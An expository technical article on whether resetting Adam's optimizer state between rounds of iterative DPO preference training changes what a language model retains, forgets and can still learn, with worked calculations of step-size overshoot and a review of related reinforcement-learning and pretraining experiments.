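# Does resetting the optimizer between alignment rounds change what a model keeps and forgets?

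## What can be kept or reset between alignment rounds

In preference training, a stage of language model development, developers show a human or automated judge two responses to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. They use this to make a model helpful, to make it refuse dangerous requests and to set its tone, work generally called alignment. Many developers repeat the process. Each cycle of collecting preference data and training the model on it is an alignment round, and each later round starts from something the previous one produced.

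A new round can inherit more than the model from the previous round. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The optimizer, the program that computes these steps, keeps running statistics. At the end of a round, a developer can save these statistics and load them for the next round, or discard them and start the optimizer afresh. This choice may change what the model retains from earlier rounds and what it can still learn in later ones. No published experiment appears to vary only the optimizer's statistics across rounds of preference training, so an answer has to come from calculation, experiments in neighbouring fields, and multi-round studies that changed several things at once.

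### A round of DPO, and a chain of rounds

The running example is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, offered it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO trains on the preferences directly. For each prompt $x$, a model produces two completions, and a judge marks one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The developer then trains the model, or policy, $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

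$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \beta\,\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before training, and $\beta$ (for example 0.1) sets how strongly the loss penalises departure from it. The term $s(y)$ is a completion's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far the policy has shifted probability from the rejected completion to the preferred one, relative to the reference.

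Training follows the gradient of this loss, the direction in which a small change of the weights alters the loss fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right].$$

The bracket on the right pushes the probability of the preferred completion up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ in front sets how much each pair counts. When the policy matches the reference, every margin is zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred completion by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10. The margin is then 2 and the factor has dropped to 0.12; at a margin of 4 it is below 0.02. As the model learns some pairs, the gradient therefore comes mostly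 from those it still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model could degenerate.

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) worked out how fast the factor shrinks for a single isolated pair under idealised continuous training. The margin grows without limit but only logarithmically, so the factor falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, however, the margin settles at $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. With one label in ten wrong, the factor on a correctly labelled pair stops falling at about 0.1. In real training, thousands of pairs share the same weights, and Xu and colleagues had to fit a calibration constant to match it, so their result predicts the shape of the decline more reliably than its speed.

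Iterative DPO chains such rounds together. In *TPMM-DPO*, for example, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each round was one pass over 12,000 preference pairs in batches of eight, or 1,500 steps. After each round, the current model generated new responses, and a larger reward model scored them to create the next round's pairs. In standard iterative DPO, which Fu and Xue used as a baseline, the policy from one round also becomes the reference policy for the next.

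After that last step, the new reference is an exact copy of the policy, so every margin returns to zero and every factor to 0.5, however small the factors had become by the end of the previous round. This changes the loss but not the model, and the gradients can become several times larger from one update to the next.

### What Adam stores

Most of the training runs in this literature use the optimizer Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or its close variant AdamW, which adds a steady shrinkage of the weights and stores the same things. Write $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$. Adam first updates two running averages, with all operations applying to each weight separately:

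$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing each by the share of the average that real gradients have filled so far:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

It then moves the weights:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

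The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the overall scale of the steps, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ have nothing to do with the $\beta$ of DPO.)

The first moment, $m$, is an average of recent gradients. It gives the updates momentum, so a weight that has been moving in one direction tends to keep moving that way for a while. With the default $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it covers roughly the last ten steps. The second moment, $v$, is an average of recent squared gradients. Dividing by its square root gives each weight its own step size, which is smaller where gradients have been larger. With the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average covers about a thousand steps, but Fu and Xue set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 for the supervised stage before their DPO rounds, which shortens it to about twenty. The step counter, $t$, is used only to correct for $m$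 and $v$ starting at zero, and the correction shrinks as $t$ grows.

These three make up the optimizer state. Multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged because the constant cancels in the division. Kingma and Ba also showed that no weight normally moves by much more than $\alpha$ in a single step. Both properties assume that the two averages come from the same stretch of training, which may not be true after a round boundary.

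A full optimizer reset sets both moments and the counter to zero, while a partial reset clears only some of them. Carry-over starts the new round with the optimizer state from the end of the old one. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) consider carry-over reasonable when successive problems are similar. Otherwise, they consider it an arbitrary choice that makes the optimizer spend steps unlearning old statistics.

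### Five things that may restart

The optimizer state is only one of the things a developer decides about at the boundary.

| | Kept | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Adam's moments and step counter continue | Moments and counter return to zero |
| Learning-rate schedule | The learning rate continues along one long decay | The learning rate returns to its warm-up or peak |
| Weights | The round begins from the previous round's model (a warm start) | The weights return, wholly or partly, to an earlier or initial model |
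| Reference policy | The original frozen model stays in place | A more recent model replaces it |
| Training data | Earlier preference pairs stay in the mix | The round uses only new pairs |

The learning-rate schedule can also be kept or restarted, though this is easy to overlook. Fu and Xue, like many others, lower the learning rate along a cosine curve to near zero. Since the learning rate multiplies every Adam step, restarting the schedule at its peak produces a burst of large steps, whether or not the moments are also reset. An experimenter who resets both at once cannot tell which one caused the change in the model.

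The word "reset" can refer to almost any row of the table. Resetting the weights moves the policy back towards an older model, while resetting the reference moves the anchor forward to the newest one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reset" in the second sense. It constructs a case in which the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, yet reinforcement learning with a fixed reference drives that probability close to zero even as average reward rises, and learning then stalls for an exponentially long time. Repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest policy mitigates the problem, because the penalty can then be strong without permanently tying the model to its starting point. The stall occurs under plain gradient ascent at a fixed learning rate, which has no moments to keep or discard, so the result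 concerns the training objective and is not evidence for resetting Adam.

The reference model can also change during a round. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a soft update, which moves the reference slightly towards the policy at every step, and a hard update, which replaces it with the current policy every so many steps. Neither update resets the policy's weights. An algorithm in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses an old and a new reference together, penalising departure from both the original supervised model and the previous policy. The "reset" in that title refers to restarting generation from a partly written response, not to a reset between rounds.

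Other studies use "reset" for several operations at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, move the weights part of the way back to the initial model, $\theta \leftarrow a\theta + (1-a)\theta_{\text{init}}$, before each repeated pass over a batch. They also replace the reference with the updated policy and mix original preference pairs back in with new ones. They call this mixing a data reset, though another developer might use that term for dropping old data. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "resetting" for randomly re-initialising the last layers of a network, or sometimes all of it. They also clear the corresponding optimizer statistics and keep the stored experience, so their gains can only be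 attributed to the combination.

The experiment closest to the question has the same difficulty. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and then ran repeated cycles of DPO, with the previous cycle's responses as the preferred ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the last cycle's weights, the trait often grew stronger from cycle to cycle. When each cycle started again from the initial model, it mostly did not. But the reference policy was whichever checkpoint began the cycle, so the two conditions differ in both weights and reference. Among the runs that restarted the weights, the trait grew stronger only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

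*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares options for three of the choices made between rounds. The first is whether to train the reward model on the latest preferences, all preferences so far, or a sample from each round. The second is how to combine reward models from different rounds. The third is whether the policy starts from the last round's policy, an interpolation, or the original supervised model. The paper does not compare keeping the optimizer state with resetting it.

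To isolate the effect of resetting the optimizer, an experimenter would save the model and its Adam state at the end of a round and train two branches from that point. Both would use the same weights, reference model, schedule and data in the same order, but one would load the saved Adam state and the other would start with that state set to zero.

### Retention, plasticity and primacy bias

Retention is how much of the behaviour learned in earlier rounds survives later training, and its loss is forgetting. Researchers in continual learning, the field that trains one network on a sequence of tasks, have long measured forgetting separately from the failure to learn. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced a metric for each and called the second failing intransigence. If $a_{l,j}$ is a model's accuracy on task $j$ after training on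 task $l$, then after task $k$

$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\left(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\right), \qquad I_k = a_k^{*} - a_{k,k}.$$

Forgetting $F_k$ is the average drop from the best past score on each old task. Intransigence $I_k$ is the gap on the new task between a reference model's accuracy $a_k^{*}$ and the accuracy of the model trained in sequence. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that differences in accuracy are a poor measure and tracks individual examples across the transition. This objection applies to alignment to some extent, because if a model stops refusing one set of harmful requests and starts refusing another of the same size, its refusal rate doesn't change.

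*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines plasticity as a network's ability to change its predictions quickly in response to new information. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), defines the loss of plasticity by comparing an experienced network with a freshly initialised one. Both are trained on the same new task with the same optimization algorithm and budget, and the loss of plasticity is the experienced network's final loss minus the fresh network's. This definition doesn't include performance on old tasks, so a network can forget everything it learned and still be fully plastic.

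This definition needs two adjustments to fit alignment rounds. First, the comparison should be with the model as it stood before the first round, because a randomly initialised language model would learn almost nothing from 12,000 preference pairs. Second, the test should be run twice, once with the experienced network's old Adam state and once after a full optimizer reset. The fresh network normally starts with a fresh optimizer, so if the experienced network keeps its old state, a poor result may reflect stale statistics rather than damaged weights. If the model learns slowly with the old state but normally after the reset, its weights are healthy.

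Primacy bias is a more specific failing. As Nikishin and colleagues define it, an agent fits its earliest data too closely, and its later learning suffers as a result. In their most drastic demonstration, they collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot, updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed ordinary training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more data points. In a second test, they took the data collected by a different agent, which performed badly because it made nine updates per step, and gave it to a newly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly, so the data was good enough but the overtrained network had been unable to use it.

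Liu and colleagues repeated the priming test with DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch of mathematics preferences, then trained it on the rest of the data in the usual way. Its mathematics performance never caught up with that of a normally trained copy, so preference training can cause primacy bias under extreme repetition. The test did not measure how much primacy bias remains in ordinary rounds, which use each pair once or a few times.

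### Three outcomes and how to detect them

An optimizer reset could affect the result of repeated alignment in three ways.

Resetting the optimizer could change how much later rounds erode earlier alignment. Suppose round one teaches a model to refuse certain requests and round two teaches it to write better code. An experimenter can score the model on a fixed set of round-one prompts after round one and again after every later round, then compare the drop between a branch that carries over the optimizer state and a branch that resets it. An optimizer that takes smaller steps will usually cause less forgetting simply because it changes the model less, so the experimenter should compare forgetting when both branches perform equally well on the round-two task.

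Resetting the optimizer could also change how firmly early preferences become fixed. Detecting this requires rounds that reward conflicting behaviour. If round one rewards long answers and round two rewards short ones, we can measure how much of the preference for long answers remains after a given amount of round-two data, compared with a model trained on round two alone. Swapping the order of the rounds gives a second check, since strong early lock-in would leave two models with different final preferences despite the same total data. The test for erosion also measures how much round-one behaviour survives, but here survival is a failure rather than a success.

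The last possibility is that the model has become less able to learn from later feedback in general. The test uses preferences unrelated to earlier rounds and measures how quickly and how far the model improves on held-out pairs, compared with the model from before round one. This loss of plasticity should slow learning even on neutral material, whereas lock-in would show up only where new data contradict old data.

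Any of these effects may be small compared with ordinary variation between runs. Roe and colleagues used an automated judge to score traits on a 100-point scale and, to avoid counting noise, treated a rise as amplification only if it was at least 15 points. Wolf and colleagues ran most of their configurations with eight random seeds. A comparison of optimizer states would need similar precautions.

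Existing practice doesn't settle which option to prefer, because two neighbouring fields have opposite defaults. Kang and Lee (2024), in *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions*, looked through public repositories and found that continual-learning code usually builds a new optimizer for each task. According to Asadi and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning code usually keeps one optimizer throughout training, even though the loss changes at regular intervals. Iterative DPO resembles both. Its data arrive in distinct batches, as in continual learning, and its loss changes whenever a copy of the model becomes the new reference, much as a reinforcement learning agent's loss changes when the agent updates the copy of itself that supplies its targets.

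## What the arithmetic of Adam predicts at a round boundary

Before anyone trains a model, Adam's formulas show how much an optimizer reset could matter. The effect depends on how long the old averages persist in the new round and how much the gradients change at the boundary.

### How long the old state lasts

Every step multiplies the stored first moment by $\beta_1$ and the stored second moment by $\beta_2$, so after $n$ steps of a new round, the values from the previous round have weights of $\beta_1^n$ and $\beta_2^n$, respectively.

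| Stored average | Steps until its weight falls below 1% | Weight left after 58 steps | After 281 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | 44 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Second moment, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 90 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Second moment, $\beta_2 = 0.99$ | about 460 | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Second moment, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | about 4,600 | 94% | 75% | 22% |

The two shorter lengths come from *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, in which Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one preference objective and then on another. A stage took about 58 steps on pairs that differed in coherence and about 281 on pairs that differed in helpfulness or harmlessness. The longest comes from Fu and Xue's rounds. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used runs of about 2,000 steps,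 and even these would retain 13% of the second moment they started with at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. In a chain of 58-step rounds at that setting, the second moment would average over more than a dozen rounds.

Published settings for $\beta_2$ range from 0.95 to 0.999. PyTorch uses 0.999 by default, and SBERT's *Training Arguments* documentation lists the same default, inherited from Hugging Face's training library. The DPO runs in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used 0.99. Those in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used 0.95, as did Roe and colleagues. Fu and Xue report $\beta_2$ for their supervised stage but not for their DPO rounds, so it is unclear whether carry-over could have mattered in those rounds.

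The stored first moment can do only limited harm. If the second moment is roughly right for the new round, leftover momentum moves a weight by at most about nine learning rates ($0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$), mostly in the first twenty steps. That is minor in a round of 1,500 steps, but not in one of 58. The movement is also more likely to be roughly at right angles to the new gradient's direction than against the progress the new round is making. Asadi and colleagues found that, in game-playing agents, the first moment had almost no similarity in direction to the first gradient after a change of target. Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of their second objective were nearly at right angles to those of the first. The second moment matters more because it lasts longer and sets the size of every step.

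### A gradient that jumps

Suppose a weight's gradient was close to zero at the end of the last round and becomes a constant $g$ at the boundary, while the old moments and the old step counter carry over. The counter is already large, so Adam's correction for zero starting values no longer does anything. After $k$ steps the first moment is $(1-0.9^k)\,g$ and, at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the second is $(1-0.999^k)\,g^2$. The size of the step relative to the learning rate is then

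$$\frac{1-0.9^k}{\sqrt{1-0.999^k}}.$$

The first step is 3.2 times the learning rate. The ratio of step size to learning rate peaks near 6.6 at step 12, is still 3.2 at step 100, and falls to 1.6 by step 500. The first moment adjusts to the new gradient within a few dozen steps, but the second takes thousands. Until then, Adam divides a full-sized gradient by a number that mostly reflects the tiny gradients from before.

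Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the general case, in which the gradient grows by a factor $c$ after a long steady period:

$$\frac{1-(1-1/c)\,\beta_1^k}{\sqrt{1-(1-1/c^2)\,\beta_2^k}}.$$

The overshoot can never exceed $c$, so a small jump does little damage at any setting. Ellis and colleagues measured the gradient norm in reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose by only about 29% under ordinary Adam when the objective changed.

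The outcome also depends on which parts of the optimizer state the developer clears. The next table gives the step as a multiple of the learning rate, again with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

| What the developer resets | Gradient unchanged at the boundary | Gradient jumps from near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (carry-over) | 1 throughout | 3.2 at first, peak 6.6 |
| Both moments and the counter (full reset) | 1 throughout | 1 throughout |
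| Both moments, but not the counter | 3.2 at first, peak 6.6 | 3.2 at first, peak 6.6 |
| The counter only | 0.32 at first, low of 0.15, then a slow recovery | 1 throughout |
| The first moment only | 0.1 at first, close to 1 after about 40 steps | 3.2 at first, peak 6.6 |
| The second moment only | 32 at first, 10 at step 10 | 3.2 at first, peak 6.6 |

With a steady gradient, only a full reset avoids distortion in both columns. Zeroing the moments but not the step counter produces the overshoot even if the new round is identical to the old one, because Adam no longer corrects for averages that start at zero. A developer could easily do this by accident. Clearing only the second moment is worse, because Adam then divides the old momentum by a number close to zero.

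A reset of the counter alone works in the opposite direction. It multiplies the step by

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}{1-\beta_1^k},$$

which at these settings is exactly the reciprocal of the overshoot. That is why it cancels a very large jump and shrinks the steps when there is no jump. Ellis and colleagues proposed it for this reason, and found that it improved game-playing agents. The result depends on $\beta_2$, however. On the first step the factor is 0.32 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, exactly 1 at 0.99 and 2.2 at 0.95, so at the last of these settings a counter reset makes the first steps larger.

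One experiment comes close to testing the third row of the table. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, trained a 160-million-parameter language model from scratch with and without Adam's correction. Training without it is equivalent to starting from zero moments with an old counter. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and a fixed learning rate, removing the correction made the final model worse. When the learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of training, the best result was the same either way, but without the correction, results were more sensitive to the choice of learning rate. The overshoot can do lasting damage, and warm-up can prevent most of it, at least in pretraining.

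### A DPO round that begins with a new reference

Iterative DPO can produce a jump of this kind by design. If every pair ended the last round at a margin of 3, the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ was 0.047 at that point. Resetting the reference returns it to 0.5, so the gradients grow 10.5-fold from one step to the next if nothing else changes.

The step sizes below are original calculations from the formula with $c = 10.5$, not measurements. They assume that the gradient keeps the same direction and its new size, that there is no noise, and that the developer uses a constant learning rate with no gradient clipping or warm-up. If the optimizer state is carried over with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the step starts at 1.9 times the learning rate, peaks at 5.3 times at step 17, and is still 1.6 times after 500 steps. The peak is 2.1 times the learning rate at $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and only 1.1 times at 0.95. After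 a full reset, the step equals the learning rate throughout. Resetting only the first moment lowers the peak at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ only slightly, from 5.3 to 5.2 times the learning rate.

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a weight would travel about 2,500 times the learning rate over 1,500 steps if the optimizer state carried over, compared with 1,500 times after a full reset. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the two distances would differ by less than 1%. The 2,500 figure is too high for real training, because the factor shrinks again as the new margins grow and most schedules lower the learning rate.

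DPO is sensitive to changes of this size. Mahadik and colleagues trained models over a grid of learning rates and values of DPO's $\beta$. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win roughly 85% of direct comparisons. The worst settings left a model rated lower than before DPO. The learning rates tried on every model size spanned only a factor of four. An overshoot that fades is milder than a learning rate that is too high throughout, but a fivefold overshoot is large enough to take seriously.

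Larger steps may not change the final model. In the single-pair theory of Xu and colleagues, Adam changes how fast the margin moves along its path but not the path itself, so resetting the optimizer could only change how soon the model reaches a given point. In real training, however, Adam keeps a separate second moment for each weight. If round one taught refusals and round two teaches coding, weights that had large gradients in round one will move too little at first, and weights that had small gradients will move too much. Keeping the old second moments therefore changes the direction of the update as well as its size, so models trained on the same data with and without a reset may end up different.

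The least certain assumption is that every pair has a margin of 3. Reported averages vary widely. In Hugging Face's published record of one DPO run, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, the mean margin on held-out pairs is 0.66. If every pair had that margin, a reference reset would increase the gradients by about half and carry-over would overshoot by 1.4 at most. In the record of another run, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2*, also from Hugging Face, the mean is 4.11. The gradients would grow 31-fold if every pair had that margin, but the model ordered only 77% of held-out pairs correctly. Each of the other 23% has a factor above 0.5, so the average factor was at least 0.12, and a reference reset could raise it no more than about fourfold. The overshoot at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ would then be at most 3.4.

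The share of correctly ordered pairs is thus a better guide than the mean margin, although the average factor only roughly measures the combined size of the gradients, which partly cancel across pairs. For the average factor to grow tenfold, the model must already order at least 90% of pairs correctly. Bhandari and colleagues report one first stage above that level, in which training on a safety dataset with a very clear signal ended with 96% of held-out pairs ordered correctly and a mean margin of 14. Training on a noisier dataset for the same objective, harmlessness, ended with 67% ordered correctly and a mean margin of 0.9. At 67%, the factor can grow at most threefold and the overshoot can reach at most 2.6. A large overshoot should therefore be most likely after a round in which the model has learned to order nearly all pairs correctly.

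Replacing the reference also changes the curvature of the loss. The DPO loss flattens as margins grow, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* proposes replacing the reference partly to restore the curvature. One part of the curvature is proportional to the factor times one minus the factor, and in the example this product rises from 0.045 to 0.25. When the loss is more sharply curved, only smaller steps are stable. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes how Adam can exceed that limit even without a round boundary. As gradients shrink, so does the second moment, which raises the effective learning rate $\alpha/\sqrt{\hat v}$. In a simple quadratic problem, the loss spikes once this rate reaches a nearly constant threshold. Carrying over the optimizer state would combine a high effective learning rate from the end of one round with the sharper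 loss at the start of the next.

Such spikes occur in large-scale training. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tracked the ratio of current squared gradients to the stored second moment in models trained on images and captions. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a sharp rise in the first layer's ratio. Lowering $\beta_2$ removed the spikes, though too low a value slowed learning. Update clipping, which divides the learning rate by the square root of the average ratio whenever that average exceeds 1, also removed them. In the DPO example, update clipping would remove the overshoot, and the step would climb smoothly from 0.19 to 1 times the learning rate.

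The more common safeguard is gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. Bhandari and colleagues set the limit at 1.0, also the default on SBERT's page. Whether clipping helps at a round boundary depends on the size of the gradients. If the norm was above 1 both before and after the reference reset, clipping reduces both gradients to the same size, so Adam receives no jump. If the norm rose from 0.05 to 0.5, clipping changes neither gradient, and the full tenfold increase reaches Adam. Readers can tell which case applies only if reports of multi-round training include gradient norms.

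### A gradient that shrinks

Gradients can also shrink at a boundary, for example when the reference stays fixed and the model already orders the new pairs correctly. The stored second moment is then too large, which makes the steps too small, and this error lasts much longer than the overshoot. After a tenfold drop at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, leftover momentum briefly keeps the steps near normal size, but they fall to 0.11 times the learning rate by step 44 and recover only to 0.21 times by step 1,500. The model would spend nearly all of Fu and Xue's round learning at about a fifth of the intended speed or less. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the step size would return to normal within about 150 steps.

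The asymmetry arises because a large old value takes many steps to fade to the level of small new ones, whereas a few large new values quickly outweigh a small old one. When the old values are large, stale optimizer state slows learning, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a loss of plasticity. But if earlier behaviour depends on the weights with large old second moments, as some continual-learning methods assume, carrying the state over would protect that behaviour by holding those weights nearly still.

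### The first steps after a full reset

A full reset has its own risk. On the first step afterwards, the corrected first moment equals the gradient and the corrected second moment equals its square, so Adam changes each weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon} \approx -\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

Every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, and the gradient determines only the direction. A weight with a gradient ten thousand times smaller than another's moves just as far. The constant $\epsilon$ does little to prevent this because it is usually $10^{-8}$, while a typical weight in a 3-billion-parameter model with a gradient norm of 1 has a gradient of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Ellis and colleagues note that reinforcement learning code often uses $10^{-5}$. That value would noticeably shrink such steps.

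With a perfectly steady gradient, moving by the learning rate is what Adam does at every step anyway. But gradients from small batches contain a lot of noise, successive ones partly cancel in the first moment, and the typical step settles well below the learning rate. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, calculated the difference for gradients that are pure noise. The steps that follow a start from zero moments exceed the settled size by a factor of

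$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\beta_1^k}{1-\beta_1^k}},$$

or 4.4 on the first step, 2.0 on the fifth and 1.1 on the twentieth.

Noise also affects carry-over. If the gradients in the DPO example were pure noise that grew 10.5-fold, the step size under carry-over at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ would peak at about 7 times its settled value and still be 3 times that value after 100 steps. Both a full reset and carry-over may therefore disturb the first few steps, but only carry-over still does after about twenty steps.

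Developers usually handle large early steps with warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero to its peak over the first part of training. Kosson and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with and without it. The model without warm-up learned faster at first, then fell behind and never caught up. Limiting the size of every update reduced the gap but did not close it, and they identified two further causes. Early updates are large compared with a new network's small initial weights, and gradients from different examples point in such similar directions at first that the network's internal representations change too fast. A model between alignment rounds no longer has small initial weights, but its gradients could become similar again if a round introduces a new kind of preference.

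Warm-up easily corrects for a full reset. If a 1,500-step round warms up over its first 10%, the step that is 4.4 times too large happens at 1/150 of the peak learning rate, and the excess has almost gone by the time the rate reaches a seventh of its peak. Carry-over is harder to correct, because gradients from the previous round can affect the second moment for longer than the warm-up lasts. The table shows the largest step in the DPO example, as a multiple of the peak learning rate.

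| $\beta_2$ | No warm-up | 28 steps (10% of 281) | 150 steps (10% of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

In a short round at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a standard 10% warm-up barely reduces the overshoot, because the warm-up ends just as the first moment has caught up and long before the second has. The vision-language models had loss spikes even though a quarter of their training was warm-up.

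Roe and colleagues used no warm-up, and one of their cycles had only 120 pairs in batches of two, or 60 steps per pass. If such a cycle began with a fresh optimizer, the unsettled first twenty steps would take up a third of the pass and would run at or close to the full learning rate.

A developer could also fill the new second moment with squared gradients from the new round before changing any weights. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes a version of this for the start of training. Because Adam still applies its usual correction, the effective learning rate starts low and rises as $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it is 3% of the target on the first step and 31% after 100 steps. At a round boundary, this would avoid the outdated averages and the sign-like first step, but training would start slowly.

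### Predictions to test

If the arithmetic is right, the effect of an optimizer reset should depend strongly on $\beta_2$. At 0.95, models trained with carry-over and with a full reset should be hard to tell apart after a round of several hundred steps. At 0.999, they should differ if gradients change substantially at the boundary. A large difference at 0.95 would mean the first few dozen steps have lasting effects, which these formulas cannot capture.

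With $\beta_2$ at 0.999 and the reference reset after a successful round, carrying over the optimizer state should move the weights further in the first few hundred steps than fully resetting it. The model should then learn the new preferences faster and probably forget more of the old ones. Much of the difference should disappear in comparisons of models that have moved equally far from the start of the round, or when update clipping limits the steps. Any remaining difference would suggest that the per-weight step sizes also matter.

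If the reference model stays fixed and the new data resemble the old, a full reset should change little beyond the first twenty steps, and warm-up should mask even that early difference. If the gradients shrink in the new round, keeping the old optimizer state should slow learning and reduce forgetting, and a full reset halfway through the round should restore normal speed at once.

An experimenter can check which case applies before training begins by computing gradients on a few batches from the new round without updating the model. Dividing the squared gradients by the saved second moment shows whether the old state would make the steps too large or too small. If the ratio is near 1 for most weights, the choice between carrying over the optimizer state and fully resetting it should hardly matter.

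## Experiments that reset only the optimizer and measure later learning

Researchers in two other fields have compared networks that differ mainly in whether Adam keeps its old state. Some trained agents to play video games, and others pretrained language models. The video game experiments are more like a sequence of alignment rounds because their loss function changes at regular intervals, while the one in pretraining does not.

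### A full reset at each change of target

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the total future reward that each action in a game will bring. Its training target is the reward it has just received plus the best estimate for the next situation. A frozen copy of the network, the target network, supplies that second estimate. With trained weights $w$ and frozen weights $\theta$, the loss on one remembered move is

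$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_\theta(s', a') - q_w(s, a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts the future. After every $K$ updates, the agent copies $w$ into $\theta$, which changes the loss at once. Adam normally continues with its old state.

Asadi and colleagues tested resetting the optimizer in Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, using 12 randomly chosen Atari games and ten random seeds. One agent kept its optimizer state throughout, while the other set both of Adam's moments and its step counter to zero whenever the target network changed. At the standard $K$ of 8,000 updates between target changes, the reset raised scores in most games. They then varied $K$ while holding the total number of updates constant. The agent with resets had the higher median score at every value except 1, where Adam restarts at every step and has no history to use.

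With resets, performance peaked at intermediate values of $K$, well below 8,000, while without them $K$ made almost no difference. Asadi and colleagues concluded that an agent with a fresh optimizer can use a new target sooner because it doesn't first have to unlearn old statistics.

A control agent reset Adam at random moments, on average once per target update. It did better than the agent with no resets but worse than the one that reset exactly at each target update. Part of the benefit therefore came from clearing Adam's statistics at any time, and part from the timing.

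Resetting the first moment alone did not help, resetting the second alone helped a lot, and resetting both worked best. This is consistent with how long each moment lasts. With $\beta_2$ set to 0.999, the old second moment lasts about a hundred times longer than the old first moment.

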